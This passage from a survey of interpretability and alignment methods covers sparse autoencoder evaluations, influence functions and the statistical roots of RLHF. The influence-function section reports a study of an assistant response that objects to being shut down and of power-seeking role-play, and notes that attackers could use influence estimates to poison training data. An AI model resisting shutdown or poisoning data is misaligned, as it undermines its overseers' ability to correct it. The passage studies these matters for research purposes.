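The best random versions came close to the fully trained autoencoders on three standard tests. In the interpretability test, a language model uses a feature's description to predict which passages activate that feature. The random versions scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On sparse probing with a single feature, the random versions scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 on both tests. In the causal editing test, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating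 French as its language. The random versions scored slightly higher on this test, at 0.73 against 0.72.

These near-ties come from different random versions, however. The full results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, show that no single version kept up on everything:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
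| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Across two models and several layers, the fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 of the 30 and on causal editing in 20, although each comparison used only three training runs.

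The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so every atom can move a long way towards a useful direction. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to about 0.31. With that change, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the atoms' freedom to move explains at most part of the result.

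The study is therefore much better evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a simple concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Contests with simple methods

Even when a random control shows that a score is meaningful, researchers still need to compare the tool with other methods on a practical task to see whether it is worth using. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. The supervised methods learned each concept from 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. The sparse autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, and an automatic description identified the feature to use for each concept.

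The first task was to detect the concept in new texts. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second was to steer the model into mentioning the concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

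3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any count gives zero overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

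Difference of means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, beat the sparse autoencoder on both tasks. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024, but they used only a handful of examples per concept.

Choosing the feature with labelled data raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which means that many of the autoencoder's errors came from poor descriptions rather than missing features. Wu and colleagues concede that the descriptions were often shallow. But 0.917 is barely better than the score from counting words, which doesn't use the language model at all, and better selection did not improve steering.

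In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders. They trained probes with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features might be less affected by these problems. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that its results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post, and that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the baselines.

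Google DeepMind had invested more than most in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), having released Gemma Scope and developed the gated and JumpReLU variants. In March 2025 its interpretability team explained why it was giving this research lower priority, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team had trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new data. This data included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

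The team expected a probe on a few autoencoder features not to rely on accidental patterns, and therefore to do better on new data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on that data, on the same scale as detection in AxBench. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored up to 0.05 lower on the new data than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

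Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their minds. They also considered the negative results from Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, known flaws in the features, and how rarely anyone had found a realistic task where autoencoders beat a good baseline. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

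### The defence

A linear probe has an advantage in these comparisons because its user has already named the concept and labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and their supporters value them mostly for finding things nobody thought to look for. In DeepMind's project, for example, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so this kind of discovery does not strictly require an autoencoder.

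In an online discussion of DeepMind's results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that sparse probing was the wrong test. He wrote that even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers should depend on only a few concepts. This makes the harmful-intent result weaker evidence about the quality of the features, but it doesn't help someone who wants to detect harmful intent. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

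Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody can collect the labels that would isolate an unwanted concept. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used features to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender, without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but maintained that most other methods would fail on harder cases of this kind. He also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to revise their views.

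Flaws in the metrics are a weaker defence of sparse autoencoders, because they cast doubt on good results as much as bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. AxBench and the harmful-intent test do not depend on those measures.

Newer variants address some of the criticism. Smith and colleagues singled out Matryoshka autoencoders, which modestly change the training objective, for reducing some known distortions of the features. But Matryoshka autoencoders were one of the three types that recovered few of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test.

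The most direct reply on steering comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With features chosen this way, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. This is good evidence that AxBench underrated them. However, the method uses labels, which gives up the main advantage of autoencoders, that they don't need any. It also keeps only the 50 best matches, while AxBench tested 500 concepts without filtering them for how well a feature could steer.

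### What earlier controls would have changed

When the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models appeared in 2022 and 2023, the random-weight test was already four or five years old, and linguists had long been testing probes on untrained networks and random labels. The early papers did include comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline, and according to Heap and colleagues, Bricken's team at Anthropic compared trained and random transformers. The interpretability scores differed clearly between the two.

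That control was run on a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models than in their largest. So if more teams had run the test in 2023, the results would probably have supported the first papers. Repeating it as the models grew would have been more valuable, because it could have shown that the scores were losing their meaning just as teams began using them to compare encoders.

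Freezing the atoms would have given a similar warning and taken little compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Simple steering baselines required even less. Wu and colleagues report that the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Another researcher in the discussion with Marks recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes classified well but steered badly, while the difference of means did both well. That result appeared only as one figure in the paper on representation engineering. AxBench found much the same pattern two years later.

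None of these comparisons could have settled in advance whether the method was worth trying. A high score for a random dictionary shows that the score is a poor guide, but the features in the trained dictionary may still be real. A baseline that needs labels also can't show how often an autoencoder will find a concept that nobody thought to label.

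## Influence functions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. They connect the model to its training data, whereas probes, patching and steering examine the model after training. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find data points that distort an estimate, and safety researchers have since used them to study behaviour such as a chatbot's objection to being shut down.

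### Removing one number

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. It is also the value θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − x)², so it can serve as a model with one parameter. Adding a small extra weight ε to the number 10 moves the best value to

θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

At ε = 0, the mean changes at a rate of 10 − 4 = 6. Each number has a weight of 1/5 in the mean, so removing 10 means setting ε to −1/5. The influence estimate is therefore 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

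The estimate falls short because it uses the slope at the starting point. When the mean is 4, the number 10 pulls it upwards with a strength of 6, the gap between them. This pull grows to 7.5 as the mean falls to 2.5, but the estimate still uses 6. The error is small for small changes. If the weight of 10 is cut by a twentieth, the estimated change is −0.06 and the true change is −0.0606.

For a model with many parameters, the estimated change from removing example z is

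change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g(z) lists how fast the loss on z would rise if each parameter increased a little. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The same gradient moves the parameters less in sharply curved directions than in nearly flat ones, because the loss on the other examples rises faster there. If two parameters have curvatures of 4 and 0.25, equal gradients move the second 16 times as far. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference in curvature.

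A researcher usually cares about one output rather than the parameters, so a second gradient turns the parameter change into a change in the loss on a query:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive result means that removing z would make the model worse on the query, so z was helping.

### Outliers and fragile estimates

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the derivative of an estimate to study how much a small amount of bad data could affect it. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, but if someone mistypes 10 as 1,000, the mean jumps to 202. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, stays at 3. As a point moves away from the rest of the data, its influence on the mean grows without limit, while its influence on the trimmed mean is bounded.

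The jackknife, a related method, leaves out each data point in turn and uses the spread of the results to judge how uncertain an estimate is. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel proposed the infinitesimal jackknife, which slightly changes each point's weight instead of deleting the point. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed similar tools for regression to identify which observations largely determined a fitted line.

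These statisticians knew that the estimate was local. In linear regression, the exact effect of deleting one point is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it affects its own prediction. In the example of the mean, h is 1/5, so the exact effect is −1.2 / 0.8 = −1.5. Cook (1986) thought Hampel's influence curve was valuable for designing robust estimators, but that it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" as a foundation for diagnostics of this kind.

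Groups of points can cause much larger errors. Suppose ten points lie at x = 1, y = 1 and two outliers lie at x = 10, y = 0. The best-fit line through the origin has a slope of about 0.05. Removing one outlier raises the slope only to 0.09 because the other still pulls the line down, an effect statisticians call masking. Removing both raises the slope to 1, a change of about 0.95, but the influence estimates for the two outliers add up to only about 0.045.

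Machine learning researchers later returned to this problem. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added the next term of the approximation, which improved estimates for groups in linear models. In the example of the mean, that term changes the estimate from −1.2 to −1.44.

### The revival in machine learning

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) repurposed the method for modern machine learning and credited Cook and Weisberg. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

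Koh and Liang never computed the whole table. A technique from 1994 gives the product of the Hessian and any vector at about the cost of an ordinary gradient, and repeated products can approximate the inverse. The principle is easiest to see with a single curvature h between 0 and 1:

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

If h is 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. If h is 0.01, the total is still more than a third too low after 100 terms. This helps explain why the algorithm, called LiSSA, can need thousands of steps on a neural network.

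Koh and Liang tested the estimates by removing individual training examples and retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential images. The curvature term was essential to the estimates. Many training images of a 7 made the model less confident about a test image of a 7, because they looked so different to the model. Without the curvature term, the estimates showed every training image of a 7 as helpful.

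The method also worked on a small convolutional network, and Koh and Liang used it to find mislabelled data. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied it to text classifiers to look for accidental patterns in the training data.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) then tested the method more widely in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with networks trained to classify iris flowers, which were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They compared the ranking of training examples by estimated influence with the ranking from retraining, using a score where 1 means the same order. A network with one hidden layer of five units scored 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper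 networks also scored lower.

The Hessian was exact, so numerical shortcuts could not explain these failures. But the iris results come from one difficult test flower and roughly the top sixth of the training examples, so the exact scores deserve little weight. On ImageNet, a large image collection, even retraining gave noisy results. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence estimates.

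### An answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three come from comparing different things:

- Retraining usually starts from the original random weights, whereas an influence function starts from the trained ones. A neural network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
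- Neural networks often have directions with no curvature, where the inverse is infinite. Researchers therefore add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature, and this holds the parameters close to their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without one example then changes the model mainly because it has trained for longer.

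The other two parts are actual errors, one from treating a curved relationship as a straight line and the other from solving the equations approximately. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three parts.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF measures how a trained model's parameters would change if the model did worse on one example while its predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values. It also penalises large changes to the parameters. For a model trained on squared error, keeping the predictions close amounts to replacing every correct answer in the training data with the model's current answer. The model is then already at a minimum of the loss, even if its training stopped early.

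They removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows how the influence estimates correlated with three possible standards, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
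| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions match the PBRF well, although for LeNet the agreement on ranking alone was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF works for finding mislabelled examples. But finding out what a model would have learned without a certain book still requires an estimate of retraining, and the results in the left-hand column give little reason to trust influence functions for that.

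Part of this problem was predictable from older statistics. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples, just as it does for a mean or a regression line. But classical influence theory assumed that there was a single best solution and that the model had reached it. Koh and Liang stated these assumptions, and Bae and colleagues went further by working out what the formula means when both fail. The PBRF is now a standard reference. Barez and colleagues teach it in their survey after noting that the original form performs poorly in practice, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to judge estimates for groups of examples.

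### A curvature shortcut from optimisation

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest model it had been applied to before had 300 million. Much of the improvement came from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse had published in 2015 as a way to train networks faster. An optimiser can use curvature to take longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. Calculating influence functions also requires the curvature, so Grosse could reuse his earlier method.

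A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table has a trillion entries. The gradient for any weight is the product of two numbers, the activation coming in and the gradient at the output. K-FAC assumes that these two numbers are statistically independent, so the large table splits into two small ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, with a million entries each. Inverting the small tables is enough to invert the large one. K-FAC also treats the layers as independent of each other.

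An improved version from 2018, EK-FAC, uses the two small tables only to choose a set of directions, then measures the curvature along each one from the data. This corrects some of the error from assuming independence, but requires a million extra measurements for a layer of this size. The extra computation is more manageable in an influence study, which needs to compute the curvature only once, than in an optimiser, which has to keep updating its estimate during training.

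Computing the gradients of the training texts was the other bottleneck. Doing this for the whole training set takes as much computation as training the model, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two remedies. One used keyword matching to select 10,000 texts per query, but this favoured texts that shared words with the query. The other compressed the gradients of many queries so that they fitted in memory together, then compared each training text's gradient with all of them in one pass. With this method, they searched at least 10 million passages.

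EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and ran much faster. But the largest model in that comparison had 810 million parameters, and the team did not compare the estimates with the results of retraining. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model therefore use an approximation that nobody had tested at that size.

### What influenced the outputs

Influence was spread over many texts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Few passages would raise the log-probability of a response by more than 0.1, an increase that makes the response about 10% more likely. The search could detect copying where it existed, since the most influential passages for six famous quotations contained the exact words.

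One query was a response in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". In the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared phrases with this response but had little to do with its meaning. One was about the Church of England in the American colonies and contained the word "existing". In the largest model, the most influential passage was from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. For two other queries, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, nearly all the top passages were articles about the dangers of advanced AI.

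Grosse and colleagues took this as support for the view that the assistant was imitating stories and descriptions rather than planning to protect itself. They called the evidence against planning weak, because a general ability to plan might come from a huge number of texts, none of which would stand out. The analysis also covered only models that had not yet been trained into assistants, and these models were smaller than the one that gave the responses.

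More surprisingly, influence depended on word order. The team made up a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much different training sentences influenced a model's ability to complete it. Rewordings had a strong influence if the name came last, but a much weaker one if it came first. Deleting the rest of the fact from the name-first sentences made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one passage had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first.

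A likely explanation is that a transformer uses mainly its early layers to process words it has read and its late layers to predict the next ones, so learning about a name in one role need not help with the other. Influence functions could miss slower kinds of learning that connect the two roles. But in September 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on made-up facts and found that the models could not recall them in reverse order, which suggests that the influence estimates reflected a real limitation of the models.

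### Better estimates and their rivals

Later work tried to improve the curvature estimate or avoid it. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) finds that more accurate curvature is worth the extra computation. Grosse and colleagues had left out the attention layers, and it was unclear whether this made the results much worse. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, in a tiny language model, leaving them out lowered an accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. It also extends the method to models that have had a second stage of training, which the 2023 study could not cover.

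*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method repeatedly shifts a trained model's parameters by small random amounts, favouring values that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on a training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example helps with the query. For the five numbers, the sampled means follow a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/5. The covariance between the sampled mean and the loss on the number 10 is then exactly −1.2, the same as the influence estimate.

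Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checked how well sampling and EK-FAC predicted the results. Sampling did about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. On the largest language models they tried, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries and training texts, but they could not check its accuracy there by retraining. EK-FAC did better on a very small language model where they could check. They note that the same covariance formula already existed in statistics as the "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife". They renamed it and adapted it to a single trained network.

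*MAGIC* (2025) returns to the original question about retraining. Training is a long series of small updates, and each depends on the weights given to the examples. MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through every update, so it doesn't need to assume that training has finished or that there is a single best solution. It predicts the effect of changing the training data almost exactly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation for one query takes about as much computation as training the model, which makes it hard to use for many queries.

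Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They train a model slightly towards a text it generated, and slightly away from it, and measure which training examples' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods. Different attribution methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever one supports a claim they already want to make about the data.

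### Tracing behaviour back to data

A controlled test needs a behaviour whose source is known. To create such behaviours, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They trained one model with those sentences and one without. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

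The best influence methods reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts. BM25, a keyword search from the 1990s, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on one of the other three grammatical patterns, and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. In that test, BM25 was also given a wrong version of each sentence, which made the important word obvious.

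Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts were harder to judge. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, so the models must have learned many facts indirectly. All these models were small, and the team trained each only once.

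For unwanted behaviour, the choice of query matters as much as the curvature. The loss on a toxic reply about cooking depends on cooking as well as toxicity, so the most influential texts may be recipes. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Concept Influence* (2026) found this kind of problem and reduced it by measuring influence on the concept itself instead of on the loss for a particular reply. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence estimates to weight the examples that go into a steering vector.

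After finding influential examples, a developer has to decide what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates often correspond weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples, and it compares both options with rewriting the examples. Attackers can also use influence functions to choose which training examples to tamper with. Researchers have tried this, but so far the attack has worked reliably only on image models.

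A developer can test a choice of data to delete by retraining one model without that data and another without a random set of the same size, then comparing the two. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences, other than obvious examples of the pattern, hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models had learned from at most about 100 million words.

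## Learning from human preferences

Some safety researchers try to train models to do what people want even when nobody can write down exactly what that is. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a statistical model turns their choices into scores, and developers train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The statistical model dates from the 1920s. Well before chatbots depended on it, mathematicians had worked out how it behaves when people disagree.

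### Scores from comparisons

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no natural unit, such as how extreme an opinion is. He had people compare two items at a time, and assumed that their impressions of an item vary around an average μ, following a bell curve with spread σ. If impressions of the two items vary independently, the chance that A beats B is

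P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952, which gives each item a single score r:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal scores are each preferred with a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The set theorist Ernst Zermelo used the same model in 1929 to rank chess players.

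Researchers fit the scores by logistic regression, as they do a linear probe, but the labels are people's choices. If three of four people prefer A to B, the best fit puts A's score log 3, or about 1.1, above B's, because the formula then gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. In RLHF, the scores come from a neural network called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.

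The next step is to train the policy, which is the system that chooses the actions or writes the text. For language models, the usual goal is a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each response y would be proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(βr(y))

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and A's reward is 1.1 higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the raters, three quarters of whom preferred A. With β = 5, it gives A 243 times as often.

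### From Tetris to language models

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a program to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing its moves. The program learned to predict this feedback and chose the move with the highest predicted reward. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the best of the other methods listed in the paper cleared 5. Some of those methods did far better, and one cleared over 586,000 lines, but only after thousands of games.

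Knox and Stone's trainers gave rewards rather than comparisons. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag introduced a method based on rankings, intended for swarms of robots. An expert may recognise good behaviour in a swarm without knowing what each robot should do, and so be unable to write a reward function or demonstrate the behaviour. In this method, a robot demonstrates a policy, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and tries again. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the demonstrations more carefully, so a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two simple simulated tasks. Around the same time, Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues developed a related framework that learned to rank the possible actions in each situation.

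Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was partly motivated by concern that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours. Raters watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

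On the robotics tasks, the results nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour to make.

Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Elo's chess ratings and *TAMER*, and say that they follow "the same basic approach" as Akrour's team. They describe their main contribution as scaling that approach up. Akrour's team had people rank whole demonstrations and computed scores as weighted sums of simple features. Christiano's team used short clips and neural networks, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They also assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time,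 because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also found that raters have to keep giving feedback during training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, and played very long rallies. The paper fully credits the immediate predecessors whose methods it repurposed. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models in 2019, to summarising in 2020 and to following instructions in 2022.

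Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour instead of comparisons. If a driver regularly takes a longer road to avoid a toll, for example, the toll probably matters more to her than the extra time. Control engineers studied the problem first, and in 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is the best possible one for some objective. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for a machine learning version in 2000. Behaviour alone can't determine the reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good. The method also needs demonstrations, which is why Christiano's and Akrour's teams turned to comparisons. Christiano and colleagues discuss this work and cite a 2016 paper with "inverse optimal control" in its title, but *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) finds little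 mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the literature on RLHF.

### A majority winner that comes second

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score for everybody. Suppose instead that 55% of raters rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results and the best-fitting scores are:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
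|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A beats each of the others in a majority vote, so voting theorists would call it the Condorcet winner. But B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time.

At the best fit, the model predicts each response's total wins correctly, since otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. For B, it predicts win rates of 63% against A and 82% against C, which add up to 145%, as do the true rates of 45% and 100%. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by comparisons won.

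Ranking options by the number of comparisons they win is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. In an example with 100 voters, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45.

B could be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of raters rank A last. But the result also depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and a language model can produce any number of those. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

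Researchers have repeatedly rediscovered the link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance of predicted and actual wins from Zermelo to Bradley and Terry, who found it independently in 1952, and then to a 2009 paper on Borda voting that states the result in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this link for RLHF and credited similar results from 2014.

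### What the scores leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

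For example, if the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who are poor and annoys everyone else by 1 point, its average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But it loses 80% of comparisons, because they record which answer each user prefers and not by how much.

Raters also have a reason to lie, as voters do under the Borda count. In the earlier example, A's supporters could rank B last even though they prefer it to C. A would then have 110 of 200 possible wins, C 100 and B 90, so A would come first.

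The Pell Grant case is hypothetical, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured an effect of hidden context. They trained reward models on an Anthropic data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

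The proposed remedy was to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response and to judge the response by the low end of that range. This cut the figure to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to about 66%. The tests covered only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

The version that reached 20.3% gives each response an average and a spread, and calculates the chance that one response beats another using Thurstone's 1927 formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention Thurstone's model earlier in the paper but don't connect it to their method when they introduce the method. The new method restores the separate spreads that Bradley and Terry's simplification had removed.

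### The return to voting theory and econometrics

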